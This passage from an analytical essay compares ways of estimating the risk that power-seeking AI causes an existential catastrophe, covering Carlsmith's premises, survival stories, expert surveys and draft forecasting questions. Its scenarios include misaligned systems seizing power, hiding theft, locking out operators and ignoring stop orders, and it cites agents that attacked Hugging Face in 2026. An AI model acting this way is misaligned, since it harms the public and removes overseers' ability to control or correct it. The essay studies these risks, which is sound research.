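Those judgements may also explain why Carlsmith treats loss of control separately. About 63% of the loss-of-control catastrophes were judged unrecoverable, compared with 36% of the others, such as pandemics, which don't resist people's efforts to recover. Including pandemics and nuclear war in Carlsmith's argument would require replacing most of his premises.

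An AI system with no objectives of its own could be dangerous if people supplied the planning. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no objectives, but its makers had planned the attack for years. A much more capable tool could do much more harm, and it might arrive before APS systems do.

Carlsmith counts agents made up largely of people, such as companies and countries, as human, so a person and such a tool don't together form an APS system, even though the person plans and understands power. He also leaves out misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. He could include both cases by removing planning and strategic awareness from the definition of an APS system, but his reason for expecting systems to seek power depends on those two conditions.

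The argument that dangerous tools will come first has also weakened. Leading AI systems already make and carry out plans, so a long period in which AI systems are highly capable but don't plan looks less likely than it did in 2021.

### Counting a catastrophe twice

Adding up separate estimates for each kind of catastrophe works only if no catastrophe belongs to two kinds. Katja Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that many could belong to more than one. People usually call a disaster misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators didn't, and an accident if it happened through error.

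Grace imagines a businessman called Bob who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his business thrive. Bob suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as companies use petrol vehicles despite climate change. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

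The outcome required Bob's choice and the AI's strange objectives, so it was both misuse and misalignment. It may also have been an accident on the part of legislators who left the decision to people like Bob. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, and Carlsmith cited her post when he told Belfield that the lines between misuse and misalignment "can get blurry".

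If a catastrophe can be both, the correct sum is

P(misalignment or misuse) = P(misalignment) + P(misuse) − P(both).

Suppose someone gives 6% to each of two descriptions of catastrophe, and 2% of all futures contain a catastrophe that fits both. The total is 10% rather than 12%, because simple addition counts that 2% twice.

The contest essay avoids this mistake by assigning all mixed cases to loss of control. For example, if a misaligned AI spread enough confusion to cause a nuclear war, the essay would count the war as loss of control. The total is then correct, but the split between 5.7% and 6.0% depends partly on that rule.

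Coups could produce many cases that combine human misuse of AI with misalignment. People who use AI to seize a country have to trust it with force, and they may have few human helpers to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power from them.

Security failures also make the line harder to draw. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that a model compromised by an adversary may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools help to detect both. But misalignment can also come from training, without any adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable.

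Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist among the twelve reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that Carlsmith's framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misuse and those from misalignment. The two could easily share causes, such as careless companies or weak governments.

A shared cause alone has little effect on the chance of at least one catastrophe when both risks are small. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society is careless. Each risk is 10% if it is and 2% if it isn't, and the two are otherwise independent. Each then averages 6%, and the chance of both is 0.52%, compared with 0.36% if they had no shared cause. The chance of at least one falls only from 11.6% to 11.5%.

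The correlation could matter more within Carlsmith's chain. Anonymous 2 suggested that misuse might provide the warning shots that lead people to change course. If criminals caused a disaster with AI before any system seriously misbehaved, governments might restrict the technology, and the credences for High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment should be lower. Someone who estimates those premises by imagining a world without misuse would miss this effect.

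### What wider premises give up

Wei Dai, who also commented on Carlsmith's draft, warned that a narrow definition of misalignment can lower the estimate just by moving some dangers into a broader category. Readers might then feel safer than they should. Dai asked Carlsmith to also publish his estimate for all existential risk from AI.

Wider premises would cover more of that risk but give less information about how a catastrophe happens. If the third premise is only that someone deploys a misaligned system, a high credence in it could mean that alignment is very hard or that developers are careless. Better research might solve the first problem, while the second calls for regulation. A single premise that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 would cover every such catastrophe without explaining how any of them would happen.

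Giving two figures, as Lifland does, is a reasonable compromise. His 30% comes from premises specific enough for people to argue about, and the difference between it and his 35–40% for all AI catastrophes shows roughly how much those premises leave out.

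## Do other ways of dividing the argument give the same answer?

Carlsmith's two versions of the argument give nearly the same estimate, 5.1% with six premises and 4.6% with three. Other published estimates range from 0.01% to 77%, but most of them also differ in the outcome, the period or the person answering, so how the argument is divided may have little to do with the spread.

### One author, two divisions

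The three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, should have a higher total than the longer version, but its total is lower, probably because of rounding. Carlsmith gives all his credences to the nearest five points. A final step of 20% makes the total 4.6%, and 25% makes it 5.7%. A total consistent with the longer version lies between these. His 35% for hard alignment covers the 208 futures in the longer version plus about 20 with weak incentives. The final step should be about 23% if none of those 20 ends in catastrophe, or about 25%, for a total of 5.6%, if they are as dangerous as the other 208.

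His positive six-step version is not an independent check, because its probabilities are the complements of the original ones and the two versions would have agreed whatever he believed. To test his estimate, he would have had to estimate the chances of survival from scratch, preferably using ways to survive that don't correspond one-to-one with the premises.

Soares's 77% on the same three premises is 17 times Carlsmith's 4.6%. The number of premises can't explain that gap, though Soares's different concept of dangerous AI may explain some of it. In an Alignment Newsletter summary, Shah lists three main disagreements about substance and one about method.

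The shorter version also makes it harder to see where Soares and Carlsmith disagree. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gap between their estimates comes from its last step, which combines the damage, the failure to recover and whether the result is an existential catastrophe. Soares also gave quick answers to all six premises, which separate these points. With those answers, Disempowerment accounts for 33% of the gap, High-Impact Failures for 15% and Catastrophe for only 2%. He and Carlsmith disagree about whether people can stop a failing system, but hardly at all about how bad it would be if people couldn't.

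### Four parts instead of six

Other people divide the argument in many ways. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that speakers' chains of reasoning about AI risk typically had four to seven premises, with a median of five and a maximum of 15. For 76% of conclusions, the argument relied on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, rearranges Carlsmith's premises into four parts: sufficiently capable systems arrive in the "not-too-distant future", some of them develop misaligned goals, some of those seek power to achieve their goals, and this leads to disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The four parts include no counterpart to Carlsmith's Incentives premise and no trillion-dollar threshold. Hadshar also replaces strategic awareness (understanding what power would do) with situational awareness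 (knowing that one is an AI and being able to tell training from deployment).

The misalignment part of Hadshar's argument is much easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's third premise, because it requires only that some capable systems have misaligned goals, while Carlsmith compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system. In 2023, Hadshar wrote that there were no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a reader could reasonably put both middle parts of Hadshar's argument close to 100%.

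Most of the doubt then has to go into the last part. If someone gives the first part 60%, each of the middle parts 95%, and the whole argument 6%, the last part must be about 11%. The 6% is about what Carlsmith gives once he includes catastrophes outside his premises. His last two premises, which are worded almost the same as Hadshar's last part, multiply to 38%. Using that figure in Hadshar's version, with the other figures unchanged, would give a total of 21%. Hadshar gives no probabilities, and judges the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

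### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The three philosophers then look for ways in which one of the premises could be false, and describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
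- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: the systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of doom by multiplying together each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. They don't commit to one set of numbers. An imagined pessimist who gives every story a 10% chance of success gets a 66% probability of doom. A moderate who gives every story 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives every story 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who puts most hope in alignment, and gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in order, gets 21.6%.

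They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and they put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Five stories would give 24%, so adding one more story with the same 25% chance lowers the estimate by about 8 percentage points.

The moderate's 6.25% doesn't directly support Carlsmith's 5.1%, because the two figures describe different events. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. The length of the period matters because a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years and 86% over 2,000. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, even when these result from terrorists misusing AI. They don't count a world governed by AI systems in which people keep a good deal of personal freedom, though Carlsmith might well call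 that disempowerment.

The word "alignment" also means something different here. Svarc objects in *Defending Alignment* that AI systems could have goals that conflict with ours without destroying us, as countries can have conflicting goals without wiping one another out. A system that took power but had no wish to destroy humanity could make the alignment story true, although Carlsmith would call it misaligned. So a 50% chance of alignment in this structure doesn't imply a 50% credence in Alignment Difficulty.

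In their reply to Svarc, Cappelen and colleagues divide the danger again, asking whether AI will seek power and self-preservation, whether humanity will treat it very badly, and whether the result will be catastrophic if both happen. The second question has no equivalent among Carlsmith's premises. Someone who thinks AI systems will mostly turn on people who mistreat them would have to factor that belief into the probabilities they assign to several of those premises.

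### What happens to futures nobody thought of

Vredenburgh describes the survival stories as reversing the usual starting point that humanity survives unless something goes wrong. Both methods multiply conditional probabilities, but they treat unlisted futures differently. Carlsmith's product leaves out any catastrophe that doesn't fit his premises, while the product of the four failure probabilities includes every future in which humanity survives for some fifth reason.

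Dung, a philosopher who has also argued premise by premise that AI will disempower humanity, concludes that Carlsmith's method gives a lower bound and the survival stories give an upper bound, and recommends using both. If a person's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one must be wrong.

This check is useful only if the same person estimates the same event by the same date. The true risk doesn't have to lie between Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate's 6.25%. Either bound can also be wrong if the credences behind it are wrong.

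Dung's main example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as a special case of oversight. But people might have no control over any of these systems, so a forecaster who pictures human overseers would probably overlook this case. Dung adds that a catch-all story for "anything else" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

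Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add this as a fifth story. They doubt they have missed much. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might skip your party, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superintelligence. They describe the four stories as "conceptual engineering", a useful way to divide up the future but not the only correct one.

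*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a response to the preprint, shows how much an estimate can depend on the list of stories. Grossi starts with someone who has no idea whether any story will succeed and so gives each one 50%. The table shows how this person's estimate changes when they divide the possibilities differently.

| Change to the four stories | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
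| Divide oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't | 9.4% |
| Also separate oversight that works by banning the research | 10.4% |
| Add one catch-all story to the original four | 3.1% |
| Replace the catch-all with four separate stories | 0.39% |

In the second row, the chance that oversight works is halved because aligned AI can't help once alignment has failed. This is a fair warning to anyone who estimated that chance without first assuming the failure, but someone who had already assumed it and still gave oversight 50% doesn't need to correct their estimate.

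The last row is a clearer case of inconsistency. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of failing, and the person then learns only that it contains four equally likely stories, the chance that all four fail should still be 50%. Each story would then have about an 84% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed. Giving each story a 50% chance instead makes the estimated risk to humanity eight times lower, only because the list is longer. Grossi acknowledges that the rule behind these numbers, giving equal probability to options you can't tell apart, is controversial. He doubts that anyone can sensibly put a number on the catch-all.

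### One question, or two

Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped to start, estimated the risk directly instead of premise by premise. Its members discussed Carlsmith's report section by section, and in 2022 eleven of them estimated the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before APS systems. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five who hadn't been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%, so the result for the same question differed by a factor of nearly two depending on who answered.

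In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith divided the argument into just two claims: superintelligent AI agents might become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do it. He set no end date and gave no probability. He wanted listeners to judge the claims separately, because someone who finds the first one silly can still admit that, if it were true, relying on the systems' good motives would be frightening.

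The second claim depends on the first. Carlsmith compares an AI system to an office worker who could embezzle money. The worker's honesty matters, but so do the bank's security and the threat of prison. As AI systems become more powerful, they have more ways to seize control and face less risk if they attempt it, so a system becomes more likely to try even if its goals stay the same.

The two claims about opportunity and motive also aren't enough to give a probability of disempowerment, because an attempt can fail. Suppose that AI systems have a real chance of taking over in 300 of 1,000 futures, try in 90 of those and succeed in 54. Multiplying the probabilities of opportunity and motive gives 9%, which is the probability of an attempt. The probability of disempowerment is 5.4%, the same as in Carlsmith's six-premise argument.

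| Version | Steps | Period | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, original | 6 | By 2070 | Existential catastrophe with all six premises true | 5.1% |
| Carlsmith, shorter | 3 | By 2070 | Existential catastrophe with all three premises true | 4.6% |
| Soares, shorter | 3 | By 2070 | The same, with his own concept of dangerous AI | 77% |
| Hadshar | 4 | "Not-too-distant future" | Existential catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking | No figure |
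| Cappelen and colleagues | 4 survival stories | A few thousand years | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | 0.01% to 66% for imagined people |
| Samotsvety | 1 | By 2100 | Misaligned AI takeover | 25% |
| Carlsmith's 2025 talk | 2 | None | Permanent, involuntary disempowerment | No figure |

Carlsmith's shortened version of the report, in *Essays on Longtermism*, doesn't provide another comparison because its estimate covers his lifetime and goes only as far as disempowerment.

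### Where the hope of correction goes

People might notice a failing system and correct it in time, and each structure accounts for this in a different place. In Carlsmith's six premises, it lowers the probabilities of High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment. In his three-premise version it lowers the final 20%, and in Hadshar's it belongs mainly in the last part. Samotsvety's forecasters must have allowed for it in their 25%, but we can't see how much. The two-claim version accounts for people keeping AI systems from getting the opportunity, but not for people making an attempt fail.

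The survival stories include correction twice. An accident could frighten governments into banning the research, or overseers could catch and disable a dangerous system. Suppose the moderate reads good news about how people respond to accidents and halves the chance that correction fails. The risk falls from 6.25% to 3.1% if the moderate halves that chance in one story, and to 1.6% if in both. The right answer depends on whether the news was about governments, overseers or both.

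The order of the stories causes another difficulty. Forecasters have to estimate the chance of a ban before they assume anything about alignment, although badly aligned systems would cause more of the accidents that lead to bans. When they later estimate the chance of alignment, they have to assume that no ban happened. That could mean the systems behaved well or that governments ignored the accidents. Only the first explanation is a reason to raise their estimate for alignment.

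Successful correction can make a later catastrophe more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody bans stronger systems, and in 2040 one of them gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. Grossi describes the opposite problem, in which a warning leads to a partial halt, safety research falls behind, and someone builds a powerful system anyway. People can allow for both possibilities in any of these structures, but they are more likely to think of them if the structure treats a ban as a separate step.

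### A fair test

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dividing the argument. Carlsmith was trying to make his versions agree, and everyone else changed something besides the division. In a proper experiment, researchers would choose one target event, such as misaligned AI systems permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity by 2070, and randomly assign people to different ways of estimating its probability. One group would estimate it directly, a second would use three steps, a third would use six, and a fourth would use a list of ways to survive.

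The groups working through premises would also need to estimate the chance that the event happens even though at least one of their premises is false. The survival group would estimate the chance that humanity escapes even if every listed story fails. Without these estimates, the totals would differ just because the lists cover different futures. Nobody should see Carlsmith's numbers, or the product of their own answers, before giving a first estimate. They could then see the product and revise their answers, and the researchers would keep both sets.

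If the totals agreed after these additions, we could conclude that the division mainly affects which futures people include. If they still differed by more than chance would explain, the division would be changing people's judgement.

The experiment would have to be large because people disagree so much to begin with. Leaving out Thorstad and Anonymous 2, whose totals are extremely low, the natural logarithms of the other ten reviewers' totals have a standard deviation of about 1.87. Suppose one division doubles people's estimates. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

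2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.87² / (ln 2)² ≈ 114 people.

Four groups would need more than 450, far more than the twelve reviewers or the 21 superforecasters in Good Judgment's first round.

Asking each person to use two divisions, in random order and some weeks apart, would keep most of the disagreement between people from affecting the comparison. If the differences between each person's two answers had half the standard deviation of answers between people, about 15 people would be enough to compare two divisions. But people might remember their first total and aim for it again, as Carlsmith did deliberately, so researchers would still need to compare the first answers separately.

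A simpler experiment could change only the damage threshold in High-Impact Failures. Half the participants would use $160 billion and the other half $1 trillion, with every other premise the same. Almost any disempowerment would exceed both thresholds, so the two groups' totals should be nearly equal. If people with the lower threshold gave High-Impact Failures a higher credence but didn't lower Disempowerment to match, their totals would be too high, and the difference between the groups would directly measure that mistake.

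## Can the premises be turned into questions that can be settled?

Timelines and High-Impact Failures can be turned into questions that events would settle, though some of their meaning would be lost. Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe can't, unless we replace them with something else, such as a survey of opinion. Comparing different ways of dividing the argument can show whether people's estimates are consistent, but we can't find out whose estimates are accurate without forecasts that can turn out to be wrong.

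### What such a question needs

A resolvable question specifies an event, how large it must be, and the date by which it must happen. It also names a source of evidence and a judge for unclear cases.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) specifies an event, a threshold and a ten-year period. But its description is only a link to a news article. It doesn't specify a source for the death toll, a judge or a rule for deciding whether AI was the cause. If terrorists killed five million people with a virus and had used a chatbot to look up laboratory methods, two honest judges could disagree.

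The threshold for harm can also make a question hard to settle. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Such harm could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage, or an intangible loss such as the collapse of democratic norms. If we value each death at $10 million, a million deaths is a hundred times worse than $100 billion of damage. Nobody has said how to tell when democratic norms have collapsed.

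A panel can judge questions like these. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" for questions that no other source can settle. But forecasters then have to predict what the panel will say instead of what will happen, and they may not notice the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute had this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group it surveys repeatedly. To make a question about AI progress scoreable, it tied the answer to the panel's own later verdict. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many people probably misread the question. Someone who expects fast progress but thinks the panel will be slow to recognise it should give different answers about the progress and about the panel's verdict. The institute corrected the wording in its report, but maintained that the problem didn't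 affect its main findings.

Carlsmith wanted sharper versions of his premises, but he warned that these can cover fewer scenarios. For example, a question about a blackout that causes a trillion dollars in damage would be fairly easy to settle, but it would leave out theft and war.

### Which premises can events settle?

A forecasting question already exists for Timelines. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts which events would change their minds about AI risk and turned the answers into forecasting questions. One of them resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that a system fitting his APS definition exists. If he isn't available, a panel decides.

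This avoids the need for a more precise definition, because Carlsmith, who wrote it, interprets it. But the question requires a system to exist, and Timelines can be true before one does. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic, so he might have to judge his employer's products. Another of their questions relies partly on test scores, including at least 75% in each of 57 academic subjects. Anyone could check those scores, but a system could pass every exam without planning anything.

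The Incentives premise is harder to settle, though sales figures give some evidence. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether revenue from deep learning will double every two years until 2030, but much of that money could come from systems that don't plan. Another of their questions is more relevant, because one condition that would satisfy it is that products that make complex purchases on their own earn at least $10 billion. Even so, a ban could keep sales at zero while the incentives stayed strong.

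The Alignment Difficulty premise compares two difficulties, and there is no date on which the comparison will be shown to be true or false. If nobody has built an aligned APS system by 2070, alignment may be very hard, or nobody may have tried. If somebody has built one, the premise could still be true, because building it may have taken an enormous effort.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore turned to surveys. One of their questions resolves as "yes" if, at the start of 2070, the leaders of the main alignment organisations put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2100 above 10%. This is a poor substitute for the premise. The leaders might say 20% because developers are careless, even though alignment is easy, or 1% because researchers solved a very hard problem in 2060. In a better version, a panel judges directly whether alignment appears difficult, but the question also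 requires politicians to be paying little attention to AI safety, which has nothing to do with the premise.

The disempowerment premise describes an event, but nobody in 2070 could confirm that the disempowerment was permanent, and after a complete takeover there might be nobody left to publish the answer. Betting has a further problem. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* points out that a trader who bets on human extinction can never collect, so traders have a reason to bet against it. Yudkowsky tried to avoid this with a market that returns everyone's stakes before the answer is known, so that traders can profit only from changes in the price. It gave a 13% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, while a similar market without this feature gave 5%. Some of the gap may be due to the kind of trader who follows Yudkowsky.

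Questions about smaller events are easier to settle. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like preventing 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. But a government could order its systems to do that, so it could happen without misalignment. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) concerns whether people would correct the problem. Its 22 forecasters gave a 69% chance that the policy response would be insufficient, but humanity could respond badly to a disaster and still keep control.

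Catastrophe is partly a judgement about values, so figures for population, income or well-being after a takeover wouldn't settle it.

### A draft question for High-Impact Failures

The fourth premise is the best candidate for a full question, because damage leaves evidence and most scenarios leave somebody to examine it. One version could be:

> By the end of 2070, will AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes have caused more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars? Damage includes destroyed property, stolen money that nobody recovers, output lost within two years, and $10 million for each death. Falls in share prices don't count. An incident counts only if it causes at least $1 billion of damage. The system must have been in use for real work, by its developer or anyone else. It must have taken or kept money, computing power, or control over people or equipment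 without permission, and then either hidden this from the people in charge or ignored their order to stop. Damage doesn't count if a person intended it, or if the system broke down or made a mistake without trying to keep control. A panel of nine accident investigators, economists and AI researchers decides by majority vote. Members can't have worked for or invested in an AI developer in the past five years. The panel publishes its answer by the end of 2073. If it can't establish the cause of an incident, the incident doesn't count.

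The value for each death and the rule about share prices come from an existing question on Manifold, a prediction market. Without the share-price rule, investors' reaction to a successful product could count as a disaster. A reader of *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* noted that the sudden popularity of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek affected technology companies by something like a trillion dollars.

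Existing questions attribute harm to AI more loosely. *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* counts a disaster if the AI system is the primary cause, roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault. It would count the collapse of a bridge that an AI designed and no human reviewed. Deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars can add up to the threshold in *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. Neither example involves seeking power, so the draft needs a further test. The draft relies on the system's behaviour because nobody can observe its objectives directly.

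The draft still gets some cases wrong. In the earlier example of 11,000 unrelated thefts of $100 million each, misaligned systems do $1.1 trillion of damage and the premise is true. But every theft is below the $1 billion minimum, so the answer is "no". Lowering the minimum would include these thefts but would require thousands of investigations.

It also excludes damage that the systems conceal well. Suppose misaligned systems that manage investments steal $2 trillion over 20 years and destroy the records. The panel can see that the money is gone but can't tell whether the systems or people took it, so it again answers "no". This mistake is worse than the first, because the most capable systems would be the best at hiding what they did.

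The opposite mistake could occur with a system that has sound objectives and runs the power grids of several countries. A software fault makes the operators' messages look like an intruder's, so the system locks the operators out, as its designers would want during a real attack. The blackout costs $1.2 trillion. The system kept control without permission and ignored an order to stop, so the answer is "yes". But it did so because of a false belief, and the premise covers only power-seeking caused by problems with a system's objectives.

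The draft question also leaves out the condition that the first three premises are true. With that condition, nobody could score the forecasts without first settling whether aligned systems were much harder to build than misaligned ones. Forecasters can avoid this by estimating the probability of the damage without the condition. Carlsmith would start with 13.5%, the product of his first four credences, and add the probability that such damage happens in a future where an earlier premise is false. He could then estimate Disempowerment on the assumption that the damage had happened. One scoreable question would replace four premises, but the forecasts wouldn't show which of those premises people disagreed about.

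### Questions that people already forecast

One of Manifold's questions has almost exactly Carlsmith's threshold and date. It covers an AI-related disaster that kills a million people or causes $1 trillion of damage before 2070. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports that traders gave it 44%, more than three times Carlsmith's 13.5%. But the disaster needn't involve an AI seeking power, so one caused by people misusing AI would also count.

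The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's May and June 2026 forecasts of the chance that an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If each death is valued at $10 million, 50 deaths equal $500 million, so the threshold for deaths is far easier to reach than the one for damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

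On the forecasting site Metaculus, two questions about AI malfunctions come closer to the premise, because they exclude disasters that people order an AI to cause. But they also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Carlsmith expects careless developers to be an important source of high-impact failures, so excluding negligence could remove many of the cases he has in mind.

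| Forecast | Harm | Deadline | Cause | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, first four premises | $1 trillion in total | 2070 | Misaligned power-seeking | 13.5% |
| Manifold | $1 trillion or 1 million deaths | Before 2070 | Any AI-related disaster | 44% |
| LEAP experts | $100 billion or 50 deaths | End of 2050 | Any AI-driven event | 62% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | $200 billion or 1,000 deaths | Before 2032 | AI malfunction | 40% |
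| Metaculus, October 2025 | $1 billion or 100 deaths | Before 2032 | AI malfunction | 80% |

Someone could agree with every probability in the table without contradiction. A broad definition can greatly raise an estimate even when the question mentions misalignment. FutureSearch gives a 59% chance that misaligned AI will cause systemic damage by 2046, and attributes the high figure partly to a definition that includes deliberate misuse.

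Questions that ask about the same motive as the premise tend to require much less harm. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* doesn't require any damage. Its forecast was 70% for a shutdown before 2050, but only 12 people contributed. In the original wording by McCaslin and colleagues, developers must try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million, after it does something like hacking or acquiring computing power on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 arguably behaved this way, but a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's restrictions on the main model amounted to disabling it.

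A question's wording can also narrowly exclude a relevant event. LEAP asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. But whether governments act before a release or just after one hardly matters for estimating whether they would step in after an AI disaster.

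### Which answers would change people's minds?

Some questions are easy to settle but have little bearing on existential risk. To find more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change their estimates. The researchers drew 75 questions from these interviews, but never finished wording some of them. They call the method "conditional trees" because each event is a branching point, with a different risk of extinction on each branch.

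They measured how much each answer would shift a forecaster's estimate on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and gives some event a 10% chance. The risk would rise to 5.5% if the event happened and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. These average out to the original 1%:

0.10 × 5.5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1%.

On the study's scale, learning the answer would remove about 11% of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. An equally alarming event with almost no chance of happening would score much lower.

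Eight forecasters with strong records, all of whom put the risk of extinction at 1% or less, rated a shortlist of questions. The researchers then compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by about 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, theirs were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Two of the popular questions, one about AI making a full-length film and one about a language model beating a top chess player, scored 0.00%.

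The ninefold advantage over the popular questions depends heavily on one forecaster. The best of the 2030 questions, about AI systems shutting people out of things like voting or their bank accounts, scored 3.55% on average. That forecaster gave this event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which produced a score of 25%. The other seven forecasters' scores average about 0.5%, and without the 25% score the advantage would shrink to about six times.

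The ratings for 2030 were also unstable. The forecasters had rated most of the same questions earlier, spending about a minute on each, and the correlation between their early and later scores was only 0.03. The comparison also favoured the new questions, because the researchers had chosen most of them for doing well in earlier ratings and the others mainly for popularity. Forecasting sites don't usually look for the questions that would be most informative about extinction.

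A separate group of 11 experts, who were more worried about AI, each rated some of the questions. They found the question of whether the world would still have no aligned AGI by 2070 the most informative. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. To settle it, somebody would have to survey safety researchers about whether a system was aligned or only pretending to be.

The two groups also seem to have pictured different futures when they considered a "yes". The answer is "yes" if every AGI is misaligned, but also if nobody has built AGI. On average, a "yes" would multiply the experts' estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a "yes" as a sign that nobody had built AGI.
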